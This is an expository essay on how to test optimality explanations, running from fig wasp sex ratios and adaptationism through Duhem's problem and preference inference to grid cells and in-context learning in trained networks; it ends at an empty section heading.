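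Real fig wasps look close to this prediction. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures of about 10% males with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. But the exact prediction also depends on inbreeding and on differences in brood size, and studies of particular species have found a poorer fit. Frank, in *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios. II*, found strong support for the predicted trend, but the proportion of males was consistently lower than predicted. Millstein, in a review of the essay collection *Adaptationism and Optimality*, describes a similar conclusion by Herre, Machado and West, who found that the theory seldom gives the right numbers for fig wasps. They add that researchers can't conclude much from this without also testing the model's assumptions.

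Many of these studies also used averages. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, repeat Orzack's complaint that biologists often reported the mean sex ratio instead of working out what each female was doing.

Greeff and Newman (2010) found that a model in which a mother wasp responds to the other female's clutch size as well as her own explained the data 36 times better than one in which she responds only to her own. Yet large clutches contained too few males, and the median selection coefficient was 0.01, roughly a 1% loss of fitness. In a population of 10,000 breeding wasps, that would make 2Ns equal to 200, so drift would be a poor explanation for why the error persists.

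Even a result in the predicted direction can be misleading. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, let females of five species lay eggs for one hour before killing the females. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when females laid for their whole lives. The females were laying most of their sons first, so a crowded female, who lays fewer eggs, has a higher proportion of sons even if she takes no account of the other mothers.

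Laying sons first can produce the trend the theory predicts. Suppose every female lays ten sons and then only daughters. If she lays 100 eggs when alone, 40 when there are two mothers and 25 when there are four, the proportions of males are 10%, 25% and 40%, which match the typical figures exactly. Selection may well have favoured laying sons first, perhaps for some other reason, but the trend would then be poor evidence that it favoured adjusting the sex ratio to the number of mothers. This is a problem for Orzack and Sober's rule that a trend in the predicted direction supports I.

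### From one trait to most traits

One failed model cannot refute a claim about most traits, so Orzack and Sober propose counting the results of many tests. If 45 of 50 suitable tests supported O, they would accept adaptationism. They thought a test of this size might be possible within about ten years, and suggested organizing an "Adaptationism Project", which they expected to be far cheaper than the Human Genome Project. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, notes that nobody had done it 28 years later.

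Zhang also complains that Orzack and Sober never justify the number 50. Fifty traits would be enough if the sample were random, since finding 45 optimal ones would put the true share between about 78% and 97%, with 95% confidence. The difficulty is getting a random sample. If only half of all traits are optimal, but biologists are nine times as likely to study an optimal trait as a suboptimal one because good design catches their attention, they should expect to find 45 optimal traits in a sample of 50.

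Deciding what counts as one trait is difficult too. Orzack and Sober counted the three *Nasonia* behaviours as a single case because at least two of them are correlated. They admit they don't know how to count a pair of correlated traits if one is optimal and the other is not. Closely related species raise a similar problem because they may have inherited an optimal trait from the same ancestor.

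### Is the test biased towards selection?

In *Testing adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (1996) argued that the proposal favours adaptationism. As Godfrey-Smith explains their objection, Orzack and Sober credit selection whenever the selection-only model fits, even if a model containing only some other factor would fit just as well. In the fig wasp case, Hamilton's formula and a fixed habit of laying sons first can give nearly the same numbers, so a researcher who tested only Hamilton's formula would credit selection for adjusting the sex ratio.

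Orzack and Sober recognized part of the problem. They discuss a case in which models with and without selection predict the same distribution of traits, and they conclude that a perfect fit in that case would not show that selection suffices, so biologists would need more data. Godfrey-Smith thinks Brandon and Rausher are still right, because the main statement of the test omits this requirement.

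Godfrey-Smith's solution is to compare models of similar complexity. If a biologist uses a model with, say, four adjustable quantities, all four could describe selection, or some could describe drift or development. Empirical adaptationism is true if, in most cases, the selection-based model fits the trait better than any other model of similar complexity. This removes the bias because the models are compared on equal terms. It also helps with a difficulty that *Adaptationism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about comparing a selection-only model with a fuller one. The fuller model will usually fit the data better simply because it is more complex, and it may do so by fitting noise.

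However, the contest answers a different question from the original test. A selection-based model could outperform every rival of its size and still fit badly. That would show that selection is the most informative single factor, but not that it is sufficient. Godfrey-Smith also drops the requirement that each individual be optimal, so a stable mixture of different types would not count against adaptationism.

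He accepts that some questions don't suit testing rival models against each other. Biologists can model why a wasp produces a certain proportion of sons, but it's hard to imagine a useful model of why there are insects. For broader questions, he suggests comparing species. If a species resembles a distant relative with a similar way of life more than it resembles a close relative with a different one, this is evidence that selection has overcome the effects of shared history.

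### Separating the causes and sampling the traits

Zhang's objections are more fundamental because they would apply to almost any general test. One is that biologists often cannot rank selection against other causes, even with perfect information. Suppose a population has three variants of a trait. The fittest is rare and disappears by chance, and selection then spreads the second fittest to everyone. Selection and drift were both essential to this outcome, and it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. Such losses must be common, because the probability that a new beneficial mutation survives drift is only about twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time.

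Zhang concedes that this doesn't directly damage Orzack and Sober's test, which compares predictions with data and doesn't rank causes. But the verdict in the example depends on when the biologist's model starts. Selection suffices only if the model starts after the fittest variant has disappeared. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang replies that tests would then cover very different lengths of time. Laboratory bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen around 2003, so a model of that trait would cover a couple of decades at most. A model of the coelacanth's deep-sea vision would have to cover about 200 million years. Zhang doubts that adding up one success of each kind means anything.

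Claim I is about a cause's importance over time, but adaptationism as Orzack and Sober state it is about most traits, so a test of it can reasonably count each trait equally. The total would not measure how important selection has been per million years of evolution, but adaptationism in this sense doesn't require that measurement. Zhang's argument is a stronger objection to using the count to judge selection's importance over time.

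The sampling objection is harder to answer. To draw a fair sample, biologists need to know what they are sampling from, and nobody has a list of all traits. It is unclear whether the eyes of two species are one trait or two. Many features can't be sampled because no biologist has yet identified them as traits. A count limited to traits that biologists have already studied would partly reflect which research received funding.

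The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions other generalizations that biologists accept without a representative sample, such as the near-universality of the genetic code. Zhang's partial answer is that some generalizations are supported by theory as well as by a tally of cases. Allen's rule, for example, holds that warm-blooded animals in cold climates tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills. The rule concerns particular features, and we have reason to expect it because shorter extremities lose less heat. We have no comparable reason to expect any particular share of all traits to be optimal. A narrower thesis would be easier to test. Biologists could list the wasp species whose sex ratios they can measure, choose fifty at random, and learn something definite about sex ratios in the listed species.

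Even a successful test of O would leave some questions open, as Novick points out. It would explain why a trait evolved instead of the other available variants, but not why different variants were unavailable. It also might not show how the population reached the best variant. One population might reach it by selection alone, while another might first need drift to carry a small group through a less fit intermediate stage. A model that predicts only the final state would fit both.

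### What biologists use the models for

Potochnik (2008) argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that most of this dispute concerns a use of optimality models that biologists seldom intend. In this strong use, a biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on the trait's evolution. Orzack and Sober's test applies to this use, which succeeds widely only if adaptationism is true. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes selection's role in the outcome, so drift or a genetic constraint may push the trait away from the predicted value without making the model wrong.

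A weak use of an optimality model can still fail if selection does not act on the trait, if the modeller has misjudged which variants do best, or if the model ignores a constraint so important that the prediction is of little interest. Potochnik gives the example of kangaroos. Even if running on two legs were better than hopping, the early stages of evolving it would make kangaroos worse at moving around, so running is very unlikely to evolve. A model that identified running as the optimum might describe its advantages accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting how kangaroos will evolve.

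A failed prediction can also be informative in the weak use. In an earlier study of *Nasonia*, Orzack found that females laying in an already occupied host did not produce the predicted proportions of sons. He suggested that a female detects a chemical signal from the previous mother and responds to it imprecisely, and that the signal is weaker when the first brood is small. This would explain both the scatter and the excess of daughters after small first broods, but he still needed evidence for it. He still valued the optimality model because it indicated which way selection might be pushing.

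Potochnik bases her claim that biologists usually intend the weak use on what they test. They check whether the trait is heritable, which variants are possible, and whether the assumed advantages and disadvantages are right. They rarely put much effort into finding out whether the trait has reached the optimum, which the strong use would require. She also quotes the biologists Jon Seger and William Stubblefield, who wrote that the hypothesis under test is "usually not that a phenotype is optimal" but that the model's specific assumptions could account for the trait.

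Orzack and Sober had noticed the same gap in the research but concluded, less charitably, that biologists were claiming optimality without doing the work needed to support it. Biologists' tests can't show which reading is right, because a researcher who never meant to claim optimality could run the same experiment as one who claimed it carelessly. Seger and Stubblefield's description favours Potochnik's reading of the usual case. But some of the studies that Orzack and Sober examined did draw conclusions about whether a trait was optimal, so at least those researchers intended the strong use.

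## Why does a mismatch not reveal which assumption was wrong?

A biologist whose optimality model fails can blame the criterion, the constraints or the assumptions about heredity. A researcher whose network misses a derived optimum also has several assumptions that could be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. Physicists can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments and about whatever else might affect the result. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which one.

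In the nineteenth century, two planets departed from the orbits astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the known planets, and a different assumption was wrong in each case. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune near that position in 1846. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. The error was in Newton's law, and Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915.

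### What a failed prediction does to each assumption

A derivation makes assumptions about the objective, the set of possible solutions and training. If all three are right, the network matches the prediction. A mismatch therefore means that at least one is wrong, but it could be any one, any two or all three.

Suppose a researcher thinks the objective and the set of solutions are each 90% likely to be right, and the assumption about training is 50% likely to be right. If these are independent and any false assumption would cause a mismatch, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 59.5%. After seeing a mismatch, the researcher should raise the probability that the objective was wrong from 10% to 17%, and the probability that the training assumption was wrong from 50% to 84%. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, 1/0.595, so the mismatch makes every assumption more doubtful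 without changing their order. A researcher who now blames training is therefore mostly relying on an opinion formed before the experiment.

The size and direction of a mismatch can help, but only if the rival explanations predict different values. Often they don't.

### Four explanations of one number

Take a network with a single weight w and a stated loss of (w − 1)². The derived optimum is w = 1, but training gives w = 0.8. Each of the four diagnoses can account for this exactly:

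- Training also penalized large weights, by 0.25w². The slope of the combined objective is 2(w − 1) + 0.5w, which is zero at w = 0.8.
- The network cannot use a weight above 0.8. The loss falls all the way to w = 1, so the best weight available is 0.8.
- Training started at w = 0 and took one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4. The slope there is −2, so the step ended at 0.8. A second step would have reached 0.96.
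- The true loss is flat from 0.8 to 1.2. Training approached from below and stopped at the near edge.

The last explanation does involve a mistake in the stated loss, which isn't flat anywhere. But the corrected loss would be the same at 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so the weight ended at 0.8 because of where it started.

A researcher who sees only the final weight cannot choose between these. Starting again at w = 1 and training until the weight stops moving separates all four:

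| Explanation | Result of restarting at w = 1 |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25w² | The weight returns to 0.8 |
| Limit of 0.8 | The network cannot start at 1 |
| Only one training step | The weight stays at 1, with a loss 0.04 lower than at 0.8 |
| Flat loss | The weight stays at 1, with the same loss as at 0.8 |

In the first case, the weight moves away from the minimum of the stated loss because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the loss. The combined objective falls from 0.25 at w = 1 to 0.20 at w = 0.8.

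The restart identifies the kind of error better than its details. A penalty of 0.4|w| would also bring the weight back to exactly 0.8, and so would training data that put the minimum of the loss at 0.8 instead of 1. The test also requires known weights that implement the derived optimum. Makkuva and colleagues supplied them for the bit source, but nobody has them for most large networks. If training uses random batches, a network on a flat stretch may also drift, as the copying networks of Arditi and colleagues did.

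### Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

The restart works because the researcher can interfere with training. Finding the wrong assumption is much harder for someone who can only watch the finished system. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who wants to infer a person's values from their behavior.

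Two unknowns describe the person. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to recover p and R.

An observer can't tell from a policy which reward and planner produced it, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. For example, a customer who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, hate tea and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preferences and order tea out of habit. All three accounts predict every order correctly. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows the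 whole policy.

Another of their constructions rewards a person for whatever the person actually does, which makes any behaviour optimal. This is close to a formal version of Lewontin's criticism that a biologist can always invent a problem that a trait solves.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the habit explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy alone. The habit explanation contains little besides the policy and a reward of zero everywhere, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

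Reversing the person's goals also makes the description barely more complex. If a planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The reversed description is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

These results make the mild assumption that operations such as reversing a sign are short in the chosen programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account of a person that we would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed goals are enough to refute the appeal to simplicity.

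People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions could not have come from observation alone. A biologist who assumes optimality likewise fixes the planner in advance, and can then work backwards to the criterion or the constraints.

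### What the training code settles

We can treat the loss as the reward function, the training procedure as the planner, and the trained network as the policy. The theorem assumes that the reward function and the planner are hidden and that the observer sees only the policy they produce. But a researcher with the training code can read both the loss and the procedure, and can also retrain with a different loss. If the habit explanation were right, training would ignore the loss, and retraining would produce the same network. A single experiment that produced a different network could refute that explanation.

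Reading the code is not always enough to identify the wrong assumption. Training can act as if the loss included a penalty that is not in the code, as the copying networks showed. Working out what the architecture can compute may take a proof. The code also specifies each training step without showing whether training ended at the best solution.

When a network acts as an agent, the goals it pursues may differ from what the code shows training rewarded. Inferring those goals from the agent's behaviour raises the original ambiguity again, which testing on more inputs won't remove. Examining the agent's internal calculations might resolve it, because the theorem covers only inferences from behaviour.

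### How to test a repair

Under Maynard Smith's rule, the data that prompted a revision can't also confirm it. The most direct way to confirm it is with independent evidence. A researcher who suspects a penalty of 0.25w² should find that number in the training settings. If it isn't there, the researcher needs another way to measure the penalty that doesn't rely on w = 0.8.

Researchers studying human perception have had to find such measurements because they can't read the brain's settings. Psychologists often compare people with an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of noisy sensory information. People who do worse than the model may be using a bad rule, or their senses may be noisier than the model assumed. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* estimated each person's visual noise from judgments of whether line segments were aligned, and also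 from a separate task of judging height. The researchers then simulated an optimal observer with the same noise. People were significantly less accurate than this observer, even when the noise was estimated from the alignment judgments.

The second task matters because a noise estimate based on people's errors may be inflated by errors that have another cause. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes an earlier study of change detection in which adding noise at the decision stage barely improved the model. That study let the sensory noise take any value, so its estimate of sensory noise may already have included the decision noise.

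A repair can also gain support by making a new prediction. Suppose we change the loss in the example to (w − 2)² and train again in the same way. With the penalty of 0.25w², the weight should end at 1.6. A penalty of 0.4|w| gives 1.8, and a limit of 0.8 still gives 0.8. The flat-loss explanation makes no prediction until we specify how the flat stretch moves. Finding 1.6 would count against several rivals but not against the explanation that training stopped after a single step, which also gives 1.6. A longer run would distinguish that explanation from the 0.25w² penalty.

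Cao and Yamins defend models of the brain by arguing that if the assumed goal and constraints were completely wrong, it would be a kind of miracle for a network trained only on a task to predict activity inside the brain. How much a successful prediction supports the assumptions depends on how many wrong models would have predicted the same activity, and researchers have to test some wrong models to find out.

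The third check is to count the free choices in each explanation. Each explanation of w = 0.8 contains a number chosen to produce 0.8, so fitting that one observation is not evidence for it. If the same penalty correctly predicted the final weight for twenty different losses, the fit would be evidence, because one chosen number would account for twenty results.

The form of a model is also a choice, and researchers can test every combination of its possible components. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* did this for a task in which people combined a noisy cue with prior information about which answers were likely. The researchers crossed three rules for choosing a response with the presence or absence of noise in reading the cue, noise in using the prior information, and occasional lapses, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 models. If adding a factor improves the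 fit whatever else is in the model, the evidence for that factor doesn't depend on one particular combination.

### Should researchers stop asking whether people are optimal?

In 2018 the psychologists Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed extensive evidence that human perceptual decisions fall short of the optimum. They sorted the failures into eight classes, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, misplaced confidence, and giving one sense too much weight when combining two. They recommended that researchers spend less effort deciding whether behaviour is optimal and more building models that explain behaviour across many tasks.

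The journal published their review together with replies from other researchers. Alan Stocker defended the optimality approach, while Wei Ji Ma recommended factorial comparison of models to identify the sources of suboptimality. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists several earlier reports of suboptimal behaviour, including findings that people failed to maximize their reward when searching among targets of unequal value. None of those studies used a factorial design, so they could not distinguish a fundamentally wrong strategy from a good strategy carried out imprecisely.

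In later work, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) tried to find where performance is lost. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* reports four experiments in which people chose between more than two options. The models indicated that most of the information in the sensory representation never reached the representation people used to decide. Yeon and Rahnev still described the origins of suboptimality as poorly understood.

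Rahnev and Denison's advice is a sensible guide to what needs explaining, but the optimum is still useful. The contour researchers needed an ideal observer to calculate how much accuracy people lost after allowing for their noisy vision.

### Measuring distance from an optimum

An optimality theory normally predicts a single best solution, and real systems almost never match it exactly. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, replace the single prediction with a probability distribution over all possible solutions. If U(w) is the utility of solution w, meaning the quantity that the theory says the system maximizes, they give w a prior probability proportional to

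exp(βU(w)).

When β is zero, every possible solution is equally probable, whatever its utility. As β grows, probability concentrates on the solutions with the highest utility, and in the limit only the optimum remains. Among all distributions with the same average utility, this distribution has the greatest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond that average.

The researcher then updates the prior with data using Bayes' rule. The measurements largely determine the answer when there is plenty of data, but when there is very little, a high β makes the answer depend more on the theory. The method also works when several solutions are equally good, because the prior gives them equal probability and the data can then distinguish between them. Młynarski and colleagues demonstrated the method on recordings from the visual cortex.

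Researchers can also estimate β. The estimate measures how strongly the observed solutions concentrate where utility is high. In the one-weight example, if U(w) = −(w − 1)², the prior is a bell curve centred on 1 with variance 1/(2β). If the squared distance from 1 averages 0.04 across many trained networks, the best estimate is β = 1/(2 × 0.04) = 12.5.

The estimate of β doesn't show which assumption caused the mismatch. Twenty networks at 0.8 give β = 12.5, and so do ten at 0.8 and ten at 1.2, although the first pattern suggests a systematic cause and the second suggests that the starting point matters. β also depends on the units of utility, because multiplying U by ten divides β by ten. If the researcher adds the penalty of 0.25w² to the utility, the twenty networks at 0.8 are all exactly at the new optimum, and the estimate of β grows without limit. This exact fit is impressive only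 if the researcher had a reason to include the penalty before seeing where the networks ended up.

### Do networks that track their position develop grid cells?

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have argued for years over a case involving grid cells that has nearly all of these problems. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal lattice covering the ground. Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex, which connects to the hippocampus, where place cells typically fire at one or a few locations. Many researchers think animals use grid cells for path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their own movements.

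Several groups trained networks to path integrate and reported that units resembling grid cells emerged. This suggested that grid cells are the optimal solution to path integration, or at least the one that training naturally finds. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimizers, output formats, seeds and other settings. The networks received velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square and had to report their position. Most learned to do so with an error below 10 centimetres. Few developed grid cells, even though one unit scoring above a threshold was enough for a network to count as a possible success.

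Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the 11,000 networks are not a random sample of possible designs and, if anything, favoured grid cells.

The output format determined whether the networks developed grids. Networks that output coordinates did not, and neither did networks that had to reproduce simulated place cells with simple bell-shaped responses. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell had a central bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Patterns that vary slowly across the arena largely cancel between the bump and the ring, and patterns that vary quickly average out within the bump. This leaves a narrow band of spacings, and adding three waves with one of these spacings can produce a hexagonal lattice.

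Other modeling choices also affected the grids. The width of the bump set their spacing, so the spacing reflected the researchers' choice and was not a prediction about the brain. Earlier papers described the output as a difference of two bell curves of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. The published formula produced no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then let the heights of the two bell curves differ and searched densely in the range where theory allowed grids, but only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the networks using the code's formula. Two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly. When the simulated place cells had varied widths and several firing locations each, as real ones do, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

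Duhem's problem affects the original successes as much as the failures. Path integration was only one of the assumptions behind a network with grid cells, so the appearance of grid cells could not show that path integration was responsible for them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that many objectives can share a solution and one objective can have many solutions, so knowing either the brain's objective or its solution does not determine the other.

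Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, whose theory was being criticized, accept that other ingredients matter. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they call nonnegative firing rates and place cells with an inhibitory surround essential. They also state that grid cells do not imply path integration, because a simpler network that only encodes position develops them as well.

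Sorscher and colleagues had replied to the criticism in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained the new results. They reported that grids persisted when the bump's width varied between 11 and 13 centimetres. They also provided code in which simple bell-shaped place cells produced lattices, though these were square.

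Schaeffer and colleagues responded by repeating their wider sweep, from 8 to 20 centimetres, with 4,096 units instead of 1,024 to match the other group's networks. The grids were still highly sensitive to width. They also found that the square lattices depended on a high dropout rate, and that lowering it removed the lattices without harming path integration. Lattices also disappeared with a different optimizer or a lower learning rate. Schaeffer and colleagues said they objected to researchers choosing an implausible output that produces grids and then crediting path integration, and that they had never objected to fine-tuning as such.

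By this point the two sides agreed on much of what the networks do. They still disagreed mainly about whether the extra ingredient belongs in a model of the brain. More training runs can't settle that question, which requires evidence about real place cells. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

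Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, also consider the output the more serious problem. They write that sensitivity to settings is "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the settings that work. But the theory needs curves with an inhibitory surround, and simple bell-shaped curves fit real place cells better.

Their review still gives path integration an important role. Real grid cells come in modules whose cells share the same spacing and orientation. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that path integration is not enough to produce grids, because it can be necessary for aligning the lattices without being sufficient to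 produce them.

To separate the ingredients, Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code with and without a requirement to path integrate, and with two measures of how well the code distinguishes positions. The linear measure keeps rewarding a code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear measure stops doing so and favours work on the positions that are still confused. With few neurons, the optimal codes were:

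| Measure | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one location each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several locations each | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last combination resembles the brain. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells were best in all four cases, so the derivation has to include the number of neurons as a constraint. Grid cells were never optimal in the left-hand column, which was useful because it suggested that path integration was missing.

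Comparing the network with brain activity has been less informative. Sorscher and colleagues found that their trained network predicted recordings from entorhinal neurons almost as well as another animal's neurons did. Cao and Yamins's argument implies that this should support the network's assumed goal. But Sorscher and colleagues also built a control that was never trained to path integrate. They made it from random firing patterns that matched only the average and the spatial correlations of the real ones, and it predicted the recordings about equally well.

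Even a network with the right lattices may use them differently from the brain. In the brain, some cells respond to both grid position and direction of movement, and their measured connections fit a mechanism that shifts activity across the grid as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington report that no optimality model has yet reproduced this mechanism. In some trained networks, cells with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the most grid-like units from their network badly damaged its path integration.

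## When was the objective wrong?

In the grid cell dispute, the published formula for the networks' target differed from the one in the code, so anyone who derived an optimum from the published formula would have had the wrong objective. That error is easy to find by reading the code, but others are harder to spot. The data or labels may contain something that the researcher didn't notice. Training may penalize some solutions, or favour simple ones, when the calculation considers only the loss. The calculation may also correctly solve a different statistical problem from the one that training solves.

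### A network that did too well

In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced a small network that they called a model of compressed computation. It has 100 inputs and one layer of 50 neurons. Each neuron computes a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For every input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries the inputs directly to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part. At any one time most inputs are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1.

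If each neuron handles one function, the network can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and must ignore the others. Each ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06, and it handled all 100 functions about equally well.

No network can beat the true optimum, so failed optimization could not explain this result. Either 50 neurons could do more than the baseline assumed, or the network was learning a different task. The first possibility interested researchers because many suspect that networks perform "computation in superposition", computing more nonlinear functions than they have neurons.

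*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2025) found that the task was different. The original model represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivered each input together with small amounts of the others. The neurons could therefore reduce the loss by cancelling this contamination as well as by computing ReLUs. In effect, their target for input i was

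ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the mixing matrix M contains the corrections for the overlaps.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the model so they could set M themselves. With M at zero, the network no longer beat 0.083. As they increased the mixing, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose again when the mixing became large. A random symmetric matrix of the right size gave nearly the same results as the original overlaps.

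The failure at zero mixing might also have occurred because a clever solution to the clean task exists but training needs the mixing to find it. Braun's group had suggested something like this. To test it, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. If the network had already learned a clever way to compute ReLUs, its loss should have stayed below the baseline. Instead, it immediately rose to the baseline or above.

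The extra work made the task easier, and the researchers haven't fully worked out how the network does it. They found that the neurons' directions lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space picked out by the mixing matrix, which suggests an explanation. Without mixing, all directions in the input matter equally, and 50 neurons have to neglect half of them. Mixing makes some directions affect the labels more, so the network can use its neurons on those and lose less by neglecting the rest.

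### Learning regression from examples

A derivation can also describe the data correctly but leave out a preference for some solutions over others. One disputed case is in-context learning, where a trained transformer learns a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). In each sequence, y equals w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25, where w is a hidden vector of eight numbers. The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of vectors, called tasks, at random from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them as w.

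Two predictors are optimal, for different populations of tasks. If only the training tasks can occur, the best estimate of w is an average of the training vectors,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum over j covers the pairs seen so far, so a vector that fits them well gets a large weight. This memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. If any vector from the normal distribution can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression,

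ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula doesn't refer to the training tasks at all.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the only pair so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives w = 1 a probability of 98% and estimates w as 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.4. If the pairs come from a new task with w = 0.5, ridge regression's estimate will approach 0.5 as more pairs arrive, but the memorizing predictor's estimate will approach 1.

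With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorizing predictor. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given them a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more sequences for each task. This pushed them back towards memorizing, as expected, up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but above the threshold it made them more like ridge regression.

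To check whether the networks needed more training, the researchers trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold was lower, for four times as long, and the threshold didn't move. They also tested whether the networks were memorizing the tasks imprecisely by blurring each remembered vector in the memorizing predictor. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, this predictor did worse on them than the transformer. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks could not explain the behaviour, and suggested that the cause was some form of implicit regularization, meaning a preference, not contained in the loss, for certain solutions.

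### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to write that preference down. They borrowed a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to a task under specified limitations. In their account, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the memorizing predictor's and that of a generalizing predictor, which in regression is ridge regression. The weight s on memorizing follows

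ln(s / (1 − s)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

N is the amount of training so far, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimate each complexity as the compressed size of the code and data that the predictor needs. They fit α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler predictor gets most of the weight. In most conditions that is the generalizing one, because it doesn't need a list of training tasks. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more, until the two terms balance at

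N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks delays this point by making the list longer and reducing the advantage of memorizing. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the training needed.

This gives the threshold a different meaning. Raventós and colleagues thought that networks above it would approach ridge regression for as long as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues reran the regression experiment with 256 and 512 tasks, both above the threshold for their networks, and found that the transformers approached both predictors at once and seemed to approach the memorizing one faster. They expect the networks would eventually memorize, perhaps after an extremely long run. If so, the training loss correctly predicts the result of a long enough run, and the original mismatch came partly from stopping early. But nobody has trained these networks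 long enough to see them switch to memorizing, and under the formula N* can become infinite if the two predictors' losses become equal.

### Did they find the objective or fit one?

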